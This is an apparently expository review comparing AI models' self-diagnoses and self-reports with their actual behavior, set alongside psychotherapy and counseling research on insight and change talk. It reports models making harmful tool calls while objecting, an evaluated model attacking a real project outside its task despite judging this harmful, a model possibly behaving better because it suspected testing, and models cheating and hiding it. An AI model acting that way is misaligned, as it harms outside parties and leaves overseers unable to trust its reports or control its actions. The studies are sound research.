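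A more direct test is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, made small random changes to the numbers in a step, told the model to answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score for a step is the average size of the two effects:

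score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a check lowers the probability of the answer from 95% to 94% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 30% to 10% when they contain errors. The effects are 0.01 and 0.20, so the score is their average, 0.105. The second test matters because a check may have no effect on the answer unless there is an error to catch.

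Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On a standard set of math problems, about 35% of steps were decorative for Kimi-K2.6, a very large recent model, and nearly 60% were for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Another large model kept most of its performance after the lowest-scoring half of the steps was removed. When a small model worked on competition problems, only 2.3% of its steps scored above 0.7.

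Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In these cases, the model wrote a correct check after an altered calculation but still gave the wrong answer. Steering the model toward using the check fixed at best about 51% of such cases. So a model can write a correct diagnosis that doesn't affect its answer. However, the method changes only numbers, so it is probably less informative about remarks such as "wait, I misread the question."

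### Corrections that don't appear in the text

A model can also correct an error without saying so. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the reasoning of four models and let them continue. On school math problems, three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. In 55% to 78% of cases, their reasoning ended in a wrong result but their final answer was right. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected the error openly in 42.7% of cases and only in the final answer in 20.1%.

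The models could have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again while writing the answer. To test this, Phan and colleagues withheld the original question and gave the models only the faulty reasoning. Some hidden corrections still occurred. This fits the earlier result that Llama was right most often when it hardly ever mentioned a planted error.

Hidden correction was much rarer with the models' own mistakes. When their unaltered reasoning on school math ended in a wrong result, the final answer was right only about 5% to 11% of the time (calculated). A planted error like 3 + 4 = 6 is easy to correct because the model would rarely make it itself. Experiments with planted errors therefore probably overstate how well models recover from their own mistakes.

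Phan and colleagues then looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to this recovery. They subtracted the average activations during ordinary right answers from those during right answers that followed faulty reasoning. The words most closely associated with this "critique vector" included "wait," "nope" and "wrongly," even though the models hadn't written a correction in those cases. After planted errors in school math, steering Qwen3-4B along the vector raised its accuracy from 77% to almost 90%, and steering it the other way lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

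The gains were much smaller on ordinary problems. The largest of the four models solved one more problem on a 30-problem math competition, raising its score from 63.3% to 66.7%. A few scores on other tests fell slightly.

### What happens when someone adds the word "wait"

In most of these studies, the model, not the experimenter, determined when a reflective phrase appeared. If the model writes the phrase mainly when it is already likely to answer wrongly, the phrase will often appear with wrong answers even if it helps. An experimenter can avoid this problem by adding the phrase to every answer.

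*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 models that either had no special reasoning training or had their reasoning mode switched off. Each model continued from an answer containing a planted error. For comparison, Tsui put the same error in the user's message. The table shows the average percentage of problems for which the models' final answer was correct.

| | Very simple tasks | School math | Harder math |
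|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's own answer | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

Tsui defines a model's blind spot as the share of its ability to correct errors that is lost when the error is its own:

blind spot = 1 − P(right | error in its own answer) / P(right | error in the user's message)

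The average blind spot was 64.5%, and adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but didn't begin to on their own. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and several of them often began their corrections with "Wait" or "But" unprompted. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Only about 5% to 10% of examples in ordinary training sets contained a word like "Wait" or "But", while examples in two large reasoning sets typically contained 30 or more such words.

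This is the strongest evidence that reflective language can cause correction, because the added "Wait" was the only change to the input. Part of the effect may come from prompting the model to keep writing, rather than from self-criticism. Some models had stopped without writing anything after the planted error, and "Wait" makes it much less natural to stop there.

But every answer in Tsui's experiment began with an error, so it can't show how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro were able to measure this by having their smallest model answer every question a second time, including those it had got right, with an added cue such as "Wait, something is not right, we need to reconsider." The cue was the same for right and wrong answers, so it didn't reveal which answers were right. In math, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Answering every question again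 without a cue would on average leave accuracy unchanged, so the cue probably helped.

But the second pass corrected about 23% of the wrong answers (50,574) and made about 23% of the right ones wrong (23,500). At those rates, a model that already got more than about half of its answers right would gain nothing. The gain was larger for the most uncertain fifth of first answers.

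## Do models that describe their faults well have fewer of them?

A user who tries several models may trust the one that describes its mistakes most frankly. That would make sense if models that describe their faults well tended to have fewer of them. Researchers can test this by comparing models' self-descriptions with their behavior, and can also look for mismatches between what a single model writes and what it does.

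### Naming a stereotype while relying on it

Lee gave six models three short answers that students had written by hand for extra credit on a biology exam. The question was "What is happiness? Are you happy?", and the writers were 17, 28 and 45 years old. Each model had to match the answers to the writers and say how confident it was. Lee chose answers that were likely to mislead, since the 17-year-old wrote the most formally and the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. In most sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the model to explain its choices.

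| | Right matches | Average confidence | Explanations with the word stem "stereotyp-" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 (19%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 (19%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 (2%) |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 (60%) |

Random matching would get 33% right. DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence, but it wrote the most self-critical explanations. In one, it wrote that it had relied on a stereotype by treating an interest in sports and a grammatical slip as signs of adolescence. It opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user.

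Lee concludes that a model can diagnose its errors well and still have poor judgment, so good diagnosis is no guide to good judgment. This is true of DeepSeek, but the conclusion depends heavily on that one model. Among the other five, the more accurate models generally used the word more often. GPT-4o did about as badly as DeepSeek and almost never used it. So the results show that a model can reflect fluently without having good judgment, but not that this is usually the case.

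Counting a word stem is also a crude measure. It doesn't separate self-blame from other uses of the word, and a model that makes more errors has more to explain. The study used only three texts, and a different set might have ranked the models differently. It also doesn't test whether explanations lead to change, because no explanation carried over to another session. Testing that would require asking the models again in the same session.

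The study suggests that a correct lesson might have helped some of the models. In some sessions, Lee told them in advance that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student might for a teacher. A good diagnosis of the usual error would be much the same. With this hint, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 63% to 84%, and Claude Fable 5 got every match right. The three weakest models didn't detectably improve, and DeepSeek scored 18%. Lee suggests that they were too close to chance for an effect to show, but a model at chance has plenty of room to improve. So DeepSeek might have gained little from its own explanations even in a session that included them.

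### Questionnaires about general habits

A self-diagnosis is usually about one error. Models can also describe their general habits, such as how cautious or wordy they are, and researchers can compare these descriptions with many samples of behavior.

For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits that vary between language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Earlier researchers had mostly used personality tests designed for people, so they might have been asking models about the wrong things. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times, and their answers fell into five groups. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to everyday requests. Three AI judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

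The models described themselves very consistently, but their descriptions had little relation to their behavior. The correlation across models between self-descriptions and people's ratings averaged 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

Noisy ratings can hide a real relationship, so it matters how high the correlation could have been. The standard formula is:

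observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of self-descriptions × reliability of ratings)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a measure that is not noise. If the self-descriptions were perfectly reliable and the ratings had a reliability of 0.50, even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only 0.71. The highest correlation this study could have found was between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the habit, so the ratings were reliable enough to reveal a strong relationship if there had been one.

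| Habit | Self-description and people's ratings | The same, corrected for noise | Self-description and AI judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user) | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Deference (staying in scope, withholding judgment) | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.14 |
| Guardedness (refusing, being cautious) | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Boldness (being original and opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
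| Verbosity (adding disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The mismatch between self-descriptions and people's ratings is clearest for guardedness, because people's ratings of that trait were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity is a partial exception. People tended to agree with models that said they added a lot of unrequested material (a correlation of 0.40), although the models' self-descriptions hardly predicted how many words they wrote (0.12). With so few models, even the 0.40 correlation could be due to chance. Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to confirm a correlation of that size.

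The other exception is responsiveness, where the models' self-descriptions agreed much more with the AI judges than with people. The difference only just reached significance (p = 0.04), and it was one of several comparisons. But if it is real, a researcher who checked these self-descriptions only against AI judges would wrongly conclude that the models had described themselves accurately.

The questionnaire may be part of the problem. When Contreras asked about the same habits through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to the original one. Perhaps models describe themselves differently in a survey than in conversation. Even then, the descriptions would be no more useful, since a user would have to know which format to believe.

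*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), an earlier study of altruism, found a somewhat stronger relationship, though it could also be due to chance. The study had 24 models rate their own altruism on 15 statements and make 17 choices between helping oneself and helping others. In one scenario, someone competing for a promotion could share an insight or keep it private. On average, the models rated their altruism at 77.5% and chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time.

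The two percentages are on different scales, so the difference of 12 points doesn't establish that the models exaggerate, though Andric reads it that way. The first is an average rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, converted to a percentage. It isn't a prediction that the model will make the altruistic choice 77.5% of the time, and a different set of choices would have produced a different gap. Some of the choices are also questionable tests of altruism, because the models were advising a friend, not acting for themselves. In one scenario, the friend could swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and a model that recommends waiting could be giving good advice.

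The correlation between self-ratings and behavior across models avoids the problem of scale. It was 0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66, so there may be a moderate relationship or none. The gap between self-rating and behavior varied a lot by model. Grok 4 Fast rated itself at 89%, but its behavior scored 56%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself lower, at 81%, but scored higher, at 85%, so the self-ratings ranked these two models in the wrong order.

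### Comparing models is different from predicting one model

Even a strong correlation across models wouldn't show that any one model behaves better after a better diagnosis. Suppose an articulate but weak model and a terse but strong one each make 100 errors, and researchers check whether each model later avoids repeating its errors.

| | Avoided after a good diagnosis | Avoided after a poor diagnosis | Avoided overall |
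|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 28% |
| Model B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 72% |

Each model avoids its error 10 percentage points more often after a good diagnosis. But Model A writes four times as many good diagnoses and avoids far fewer errors, so comparing the models would make good diagnoses appear to predict worse behavior. Conversely, stronger models might write better diagnoses and make fewer errors, even if the quality of a particular diagnosis doesn't predict what that model does next.

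Comparing different models helps someone choose one, while comparisons within a model help someone decide whether to rely on it after reading a particular diagnosis. The evidence from Lee's explanations, the questionnaires and the altruism ratings is all about differences between models.

Lee did make the second kind of comparison for confidence. Average confidence differed widely between models, but within each model, confidence was only weakly related to whether a match was right. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation was just 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were on average more confident when they were wrong.

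### Objecting to an action while taking it

A model's calls to software tools allow a more direct comparison of what it says with what it does, because both come from the same session. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models 108 unethical workplace requests, such as setting a hiring filter to show only men. It varied the language, the pressure on the model and the model's general instructions across 194,400 trials. The models had 21 ordinary office tools that they could use properly or improperly.

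In 16,822 trials, the model made a substantive tool call, meaning one that did more than look something up and contained real details. An AI judge found that the model simply complied with the request in 86% of these trials. In another 8.57%, the model made a harmful call and also refused or objected in words. Qwen3-14B, for example, tried to arrange a bribe while objecting that it was illegal. When the researchers ran these contradictory calls in a simulated company, 69% changed something there, so the calls were often not harmless despite the refusal.

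The rate was 50% for Llama-4-Scout and 38% for Llama-3.1-8B, and these two models produced about half of all the contradictions (calculated from the paper's counts). Several models had none. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so they could not contradict themselves in this way.

The overall figure is uncertain. One researcher labeled 83 of the Portuguese cases by hand and agreed with only two-thirds of the contradictions the judge had identified. Correcting for the judge's errors gives a rate of about 13%, but the true rate could be between 5% and 24%. The judge also read the final text, which usually comes after the tool calls, so some objections may have been written too late to prevent the action.

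The 8.57% is a share of tool calls, not of refusals. The share of refusals that came with a harmful call is much smaller. The models made no tool call in about 177,000 trials. If at least half of those trials were refusals, fewer than 2% of all refusals and objections came with a harmful call. For most of these models, a refusal was a good sign, though not proof, that the model had not done what it was asked.

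### Judging an action when asked and when acting

A more serious mismatch appeared in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, software often condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from it. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the evaluation. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the target.

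With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. As the researchers added more, it gave this answer more often but still continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When explicitly instructed not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. So telling the model what to do changed its behavior far more than giving it facts from which it could draw the right conclusion.

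The model answered and acted in separate runs, so when it acted, its input did not include its own statement that the attack would be harmful. The replay therefore shows that such a statement poorly predicts what the model will do, but not whether making the statement first would have stopped the model from attacking.

Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, often alongside a claim that the target was simulated. Considering the harm therefore did not always prevent the attack. When the researchers asked models directly whether the target was real, the answers often contained clearly invalid arguments, all favoring the view that it was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably because its training favored completing tasks. The replay really was a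 simulation, which complicates this explanation, but the arguments were still invalid.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but it also seemed more aware that the researchers might be testing it, so its better conduct may not carry over to situations that don't look like tests.

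### Training models to confess

Models that don't reliably act on their own judgments might still report what they have done. In 2025, OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after their main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for an honest confession did not depend on how well the model did the task, and the confessions missed few cases of misbehavior.

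The honesty reward therefore depended on accurate reports, not on better conduct. Separating the two rewards makes sense, because a model that lost task reward whenever it confessed would learn to hide its misbehavior. But with separate rewards, confessions can become much more honest while behavior stays the same. Suppose a model cheats on 10 of 100 tasks and admits it twice. After training, it still cheats on 10 but admits it nine times. Someone who counted only confessions would think the model had got much worse.

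Training on confessions could still change a model's later answers, since it alters the weights that produce them. *Split Personality Training* points out that this could make a model worse at its tasks. It could also make a model behave better, but a low rate of misbehavior missed by confessions is not evidence of that. To find out, researchers would need to measure misbehavior before and after training without relying on confessions.

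A related method, self-report fine-tuning, trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives that they had not been trained to reveal. The result is useful for detecting such objectives, but a model can admit to an objective and still pursue it.

*Split Personality Training* goes further and prevents the honesty training from affecting the main answer at all. It trains a small set of additional weights to produce the honest report, and these weights are inactive while the model writes its answer. The reports could still lead to better behavior if developers used them to find problems and fixed them separately.

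### When self-knowledge does affect choices

Models may still have usable information about themselves. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2026) tested whether 17 models could act on such information without having to describe it. In one game, a model first saw how well a simulated teammate answered 50 questions. It then chose whether to answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible between them.

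Some models tended to hand over questions they were likely to get wrong, even after Ackerman accounted for visible signs of difficulty. The correlations were modest, at most about 0.3 to 0.5, and varied between sets of questions. The models also relied heavily on how difficult a question looked. Newer and more capable models generally did better, so self-descriptions may become more useful if models learn to base them on the information they use to decide which questions to hand over.

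Ackerman's second game is closer to correcting an error. The model was told that its previous answer to a question was wrong, but it couldn't see that answer. To avoid repeating it, the model had to work out what it would probably have said. Many of the models changed their answers more often than when they were told only that their response had been lost. But only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so on both sets of questions in a way that simpler strategies, such as answering more randomly, couldn't explain. Models that did well at this game didn't necessarily do well at the first, so knowing that an answer is likely to be wrong seems to be a different skill from knowing which wrong answer to avoid.

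## Does insight gained in psychotherapy lead to improvement?

Therapists have argued about a human version of this problem since 1895, when Sigmund Freud and Josef Breuer proposed that neurotic symptoms would disappear if patients became aware of repressed memories. Later psychoanalysts stressed that insight involves feeling as well as thinking.

In most of this research, insight means a patient's understanding of how their past and present experiences are connected, what their relationships are typically like, and how their difficulties with other people relate to their feelings and symptoms. For example, a man might realize that he withdraws from partners who get close to him because he expects them to reject him, as a parent did, and that his low moods usually follow. (Psychiatrists also use the word differently, to mean a patient's recognition that they are ill.) Insight into such patterns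 is broader than a model's diagnosis of one error and more like a model's description of its general habits. In theory, it helps patients by giving them a sense of control and letting them find better ways to behave.

### How closely insight and improvement go together

*Association Between Insight and Outcome of Psychotherapy* (Jennissen, Huber and colleagues, 2018) combined 23 correlations between insight and outcome from 22 studies with 1,112 patients. Patients with more insight tended to do better, with an average correlation of 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.40).

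A correlation of 0.31 means that insight and outcome share about 10% of their variation (0.31² = 0.096). If both measures follow a normal curve, about 60% of patients with above-average insight would also have above-average outcomes, compared with about 40% of those with below-average insight (calculated). The relationship is modest, but about as strong as the one between a therapist's empathy and the outcome of therapy.

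The correlations varied a lot between studies, from −0.08 to 0.68, and 11 of the 23 were not statistically significant. Jennissen and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the variation reflected real differences between studies. On their figures, the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6 (calculated). Differences in measurement may explain some of the variation, since the 22 studies used 18 measures of insight and 27 measures of outcome.

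The studies also differed in what they correlated. The counts below come from the paper's table, and the patient totals are calculated from it.

| What the study correlated | Correlations | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Insight and outcome in the same session | 5 | 209 |
| Insight and a later outcome | 3 | 59 |
| Insight and change in outcome | 6 | 331 |
| Change in insight and change in outcome | 9 | 513 |

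Only three correlations, from 59 patients, clearly relate insight to a later outcome. Jennissen and colleagues consider the last row more rigorous than the others because it shows that the patients who gained insight were also the ones who improved. But if both changes happened over the same months, the correlation can't show which came first. Patients may find it easier to reflect on themselves once they feel better.

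Jennissen and colleagues found many other weaknesses in the studies. Most of the samples were too small, unrepresentative or poorly described. About a third of the studies used imprecise or poorly tested measures. About half had problems that could bias the correlation, such as patients dropping out, unclear timing, or the same person rating both insight and outcome. A clinician who thinks a patient is doing well may rate that patient as more insightful, and an articulate patient may seem to understand more than they do. None of the studies was preregistered, and none reported that the insight raters were blind to information that might sway them.

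Unpublished studies seem less of a concern, because a standard correction for them slightly raised the average correlation, to 0.35. Still, Paserpskyte systematically reviewed 20 studies and found only tentative evidence that insight gained in therapy affects the outcome. In *Insight Into Insight in Psychotherapy*, an editorial on the meta-analysis, Høglend (2018) warns that insight may result from improvement or just be a sign of some other process.

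### A trial that removed one part of the therapy

In a dismantling trial, researchers test one part of a treatment by randomly assigning patients to the full treatment or to the same treatment without that part. Removing the critique step from a model's self-correction is a similar test.

Per Høglend led a trial of this kind in Norway, the First Experimental Study of Transference-interpretation (FEST). It tested a technique in which the therapist explores how the patient relates to the therapist and connects this to the patient's other relationships. For example, a therapist might point out to a patient who struggles to say no to family and colleagues that they have just managed to ask for a different appointment.

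Earlier evidence on the technique was hard to interpret. *Exploration of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Psychotherapy* (Høglend, 2014) describes eight studies in which patients did worse when their therapists used it more often. But therapists use it more with difficult patients and when therapy is going badly, which could explain at least part of this result. Reflective phrases in models' reasoning are hard to interpret for the same reason.

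In FEST, the researchers assigned 52 patients to a year of weekly therapy with these interpretations and 48 to a year without them. The patients had depression, anxiety, personality disorders or relationship problems. The same seven therapists treated both groups, after training in both versions for up to four years. In the comparison group they still offered interpretations, but only of relationships outside therapy. So both groups received therapy that sought insight, but in different ways.

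The therapists mostly kept to the plan. Raters listened to about 450 recorded sessions and scored the therapists' use of the technique from 0 to 4. The average was 1.7 in one group and 0.1 in the other. Other clinicians, who didn't know which therapy a patient had received, assessed the patients before therapy, when it ended, and one and three years after that.

Both groups improved during therapy and continued to improve afterwards. They did not differ significantly on either main outcome at any point.

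The result was different for the 44 patients whom clinicians had rated before therapy, on the Quality of Object Relations Scale, as having a lifelong history of poorer relationships. The main measure was the Psychodynamic Functioning Scales, on which clinicians rate relationships, handling of feelings, insight and problem solving from 1 to 100. At the end of therapy, patients in this group who had received the interpretations scored 3.1 points higher than those who hadn't. The difference was 3.0 points a year later and 2.2 points after three years. Patients with better relationships did about equally well with either therapy.

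This subgroup result is promising but uncertain. The researchers had planned to examine it, but they had expected patients with better relationships to benefit more. The 90% confidence interval for the difference after three years, −1.1 to 5.4, includes zero. The patients' own answers to a questionnaire about interpersonal problems showed no significant effect of this kind. However, 58% of the comparison patients in this subgroup consulted a mental health professional during the follow-up, compared with 28% of the others, which may have narrowed the gap.

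### Did insight produce the benefit?

The random assignment could show that the interpretations helped some patients, but not why. To find out, the researchers tested whether insight was a mediator, meaning a variable through which a treatment produces its effect. In its simplest form, this kind of analysis uses two equations:

gain in insight = a × treatment + other influences

improvement = c′ × treatment + b × gain in insight + other influences

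Treatment is 1 for patients who received the interpretations and 0 for those who did not. The number a is the extra insight that the interpretations produce, and b is how much improvement goes with each extra point of insight among patients who had the same treatment. The effect of treatment that passes through insight is a × b, and c′ is the rest of its effect.

Johansson and colleagues published this analysis in 2010. They measured insight with one of the six Psychodynamic Functioning Scales, which covers how well patients understand, intellectually and emotionally, their inner conflicts and personal patterns and how these connect to past experience. Hersoug reports in *Tolkning av overføringer gir innsikt og langtidseffekt*, a Norwegian summary of the results, that insight increased twice as much with the interpretations as without them. For patients with poorer relationships, this gain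 statistically explained the long-term benefit.

Hersoug doesn't limit the doubling to those patients. If it applies to everyone in the trial, one group gained twice as much insight on average as the other, with no detectable difference in average outcome. So extra insight may help only certain patients.

Høglend and Hagtvet (2019), in *Change Mechanisms in Psychotherapy*, added a second possible mediator, tolerance for affects, which reflects how aware patients are of their feelings and how well they can bear them. In the best-fitting model, patients with poorer relationships benefited through gains in both insight and tolerance for affects. Part of insight's effect came through tolerance for affects, and accounting for this significantly reduced the effect of insight itself. Perhaps understanding a problem helps partly by making the feelings around it easier to bear.

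Høglend and Hagtvet found this pattern both in clinicians' ratings of the patients' relationships and in the patients' own reports. The patients' reports matter because clinicians rated insight and relationships in the same assessment, so their impressions of a patient could have influenced both scores. But the clinicians rated insight and tolerance for affects only before and after the year of therapy, so we can't tell which changed first. And although the model explained the benefit only when it included both gains, this doesn't mean every patient needs both.

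### Why randomizing the therapy doesn't randomize the insight

Within each group, patients gained different amounts of insight, and the researchers didn't control how much. So b is still a correlation, although random assignment supports a causal reading of a.

Suppose that insight has no effect and that patients improve because they come to trust their therapist. Trust makes them reflect more and get on better with other people. In an invented trial, the therapist's interpretations lead more patients to trust the therapist. Patients who come to trust the therapist gain 10 points of insight and 5 points of functioning, while the others gain 2 points and 1 point.

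| | With interpretations | Without interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who come to trust the therapist | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Average gain in insight | 6 points | 4 points |
| Average gain in functioning | 3 points | 2 points |

The interpretations add 2 points of insight, so a is 2. In both groups, functioning is half a point higher for each extra point of insight, so b is 0.5. The estimated effect through insight is 2 × 0.5 = 1 point, which is the entire difference in functioning between the groups. The analysis therefore attributes the whole difference to insight, but the example was constructed so that insight has no effect, and a therapist who increased patients' insight without gaining their trust would not help them.

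In a 2014 review, Høglend acknowledges that researchers can't experimentally control the link between insight and outcome, and that the real cause could be an unknown variable that goes along with insight. Researchers can adjust for other explanations, as Høglend and Hagtvet did with tolerance for affects, but only for those they have measured.

The effect of insight is easier to study in language models than in patients, because an experimenter can give a model a sham diagnosis and keep everything else the same, while no one can change a patient's insight alone.

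Later trials also randomize the therapy rather than insight, so any role they find for insight depends on the same kind of correlation. Ulberg, Hummelen and colleagues (2021), in *The first experimental study of transference work–in teenagers (FEST–IT)*, used the dismantling design with depressed adolescents. *Personality Disorders as a Possible Moderator of the Effects of Relational Interventions*, a later paper from the same trial, reports that this time the interpretations reduced depressive symptoms. That strengthens the case for the technique, but it may have worked for reasons other than insight. Røssberg, Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms of change and heterogeneous treatment effects*, planned a trial of how psychodynamic and cognitive-behavioral therapy produce change in depression.

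### Does insight come before improvement?

If patients gain insight first and improve later, the improvement can't have produced the insight. *Recovery and Nonrecovery After Psychotherapy With Transference Interpretation* (2018) describes two women from the Norwegian trial, called Anne and Jayne in the paper, whose scores seem to fit this order. Both had a history of poorer relationships, and the same therapist gave both of them transference interpretations. Three years after therapy, Anne had recovered on every outcome measure and Jayne on none.

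| | Before therapy | End of therapy | One year later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne, insight | 62 | 72 | 75 | 80 |
| Anne, overall functioning | 62.8 | 66.4 | 71.5 | 75.9 |
| Jayne, insight | 62 | 50 | 66 | 65 |
| Jayne, overall functioning | 60.6 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 68.3 |

Anne's insight rose by 10 points during therapy, and most of her improvement in functioning came afterwards. Jayne's insight fell during therapy, and her functioning changed little until later.

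But the women also differed in other ways that could explain both sets of scores. Anne was more motivated before therapy and more open during it. Jayne had experienced abuse in childhood and had more symptoms, and the therapist reacted to her more negatively. Insight is also one of the six scales that make up the overall functioning score. If that score is a simple average, the rise in Anne's insight accounts for about 1.7 of the 3.6 points her overall score gained during therapy. The two scores would therefore correlate to some extent even if insight had no effect on the other five scales.

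*Insight as a mechanism of change in dynamic therapy for major depressive disorder* (Jennissen, Connolly Gibbons and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence on timing. In this trial, 100 depressed patients received up to 16 sessions of either cognitive or dynamic therapy. At the start, after two months and after five months, the researchers measured depression with the Hamilton Depression Inventory and used another scale to measure insight into conflictual relationship patterns.

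In dynamic therapy, patients who gained more insight in the first two months saw their depression fall more over the next three. In cognitive therapy, early gains in insight did not significantly predict later improvement. The difference between the two therapies was not itself significant, so the study doesn't establish that insight matters more in dynamic therapy.

This is stronger evidence than most of the correlations in the meta-analysis, because the gain in insight came before the improvement it predicted. Both could still have a common cause. For instance, a patient already starting to recover in the second month may reflect more and also keep recovering.

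The result also comes mainly from comparing patients with one another. Those who gain insight early may have more education or more supportive friends, and either could help them recover. Comparisons between language models have the same weakness.

By measuring insight and symptoms at every session, researchers could test whether a patient's symptoms tend to fall after sessions in which that patient shows more insight than usual. Because this compares each patient with themselves, education and other stable differences between patients couldn't explain such a pattern. Trust in the therapist still might, because it can change from week to week.

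### Improvement without insight, and insight without improvement

Patients can evidently improve without gaining this kind of insight. Høglend's 2014 review cites several studies suggesting that dynamic therapy increases self-understanding but that cognitive-behavioral therapy and antidepressants do not. Yet most meta-analyses find that different kinds of therapy work about equally well, as Høglend's editorial notes. But cognitive-behavioral therapy teaches patients to notice their automatic negative thoughts, so they may gain self-understanding that the insight scales don't measure.

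Some patients also report gaining insight without getting better. In *No Change?*, De Smet, Meganck and colleagues (2019) interviewed patients after a Belgian trial of therapy for depression. They selected 19 whose scores on the Beck Depression Inventory, a symptom questionnaire, had changed by less than 9.6 points, too little to count as reliable change. Eight had received cognitive-behavioral therapy and 11 psychodynamic therapy, and they had attended an average of 17 sessions.

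The patients described benefits from these treatments, including greater stability, personal strength and insight, though many would call the treatments failures. The patients also wanted to change further but felt unable to, which De Smet and colleagues describe as being "stuck between knowing versus doing."

The interviews can't show whether the patients' understanding was accurate. The study also didn't include recovered patients, who may have gained more insight or a different kind. The patients attributed their remaining problems to the limits of therapy, their own resistance and stress in their lives.

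## Do people who can name their problem or promise to change act differently?

Some research on counseling compares people's words with their behavior more directly than studies of insight do. Motivational interviewing is a style of counseling for people with mixed feelings about changing a habit. The counselor asks open questions and reflects what the person says, without arguing. Someone who drinks too much might say "I need to cut down" and then "but all my friends drink." Researchers call the first statement change talk and the second sustain talk.

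In theory, people who hear themselves argue for change become more likely to change. To test this, researchers record counseling sessions, have trained raters count how often clients name their problem or promise to change, and measure the clients' behavior weeks or months later.

### What people say in counseling and what they do afterwards

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 studies with 3,025 participants. Most of the studies were about alcohol or other drugs, and most participants had not been seeking treatment. The table shows how participants' statements correlated with later risk behavior, such as drinking. A positive number means that people who made more statements of that kind tended to show more risk behavior later.

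| What the raters counted | Correlation with later risk behavior | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change talk | about 0 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Sustain talk | 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.24 |
| Change talk as a share of both | −0.16 | −0.22 to −0.10 |

The amount of change talk did not predict outcomes, but sustain talk weakly predicted worse ones. If sustain talk and risk behavior both follow a normal curve, about 56% of people with above-average sustain talk would later have above-average risk behavior, compared with about 44% of other people (calculated). The correlations for change talk and sustain talk are both weaker than the average correlation of 0.31 between insight and the outcome of psychotherapy.

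The share of change talk predicted behavior even though the amount didn't, but the share also depends on sustain talk. Suppose two people each make 40 statements in favor of change, and one makes 10 against it while the other makes 40. Their shares are 80% and 50%. The correlation for the share could therefore come entirely from sustain talk. Or change talk may matter, but talkative people make more statements of both kinds, which hides the relationship in a simple count. We can't tell from the pooled results which explanation is right.

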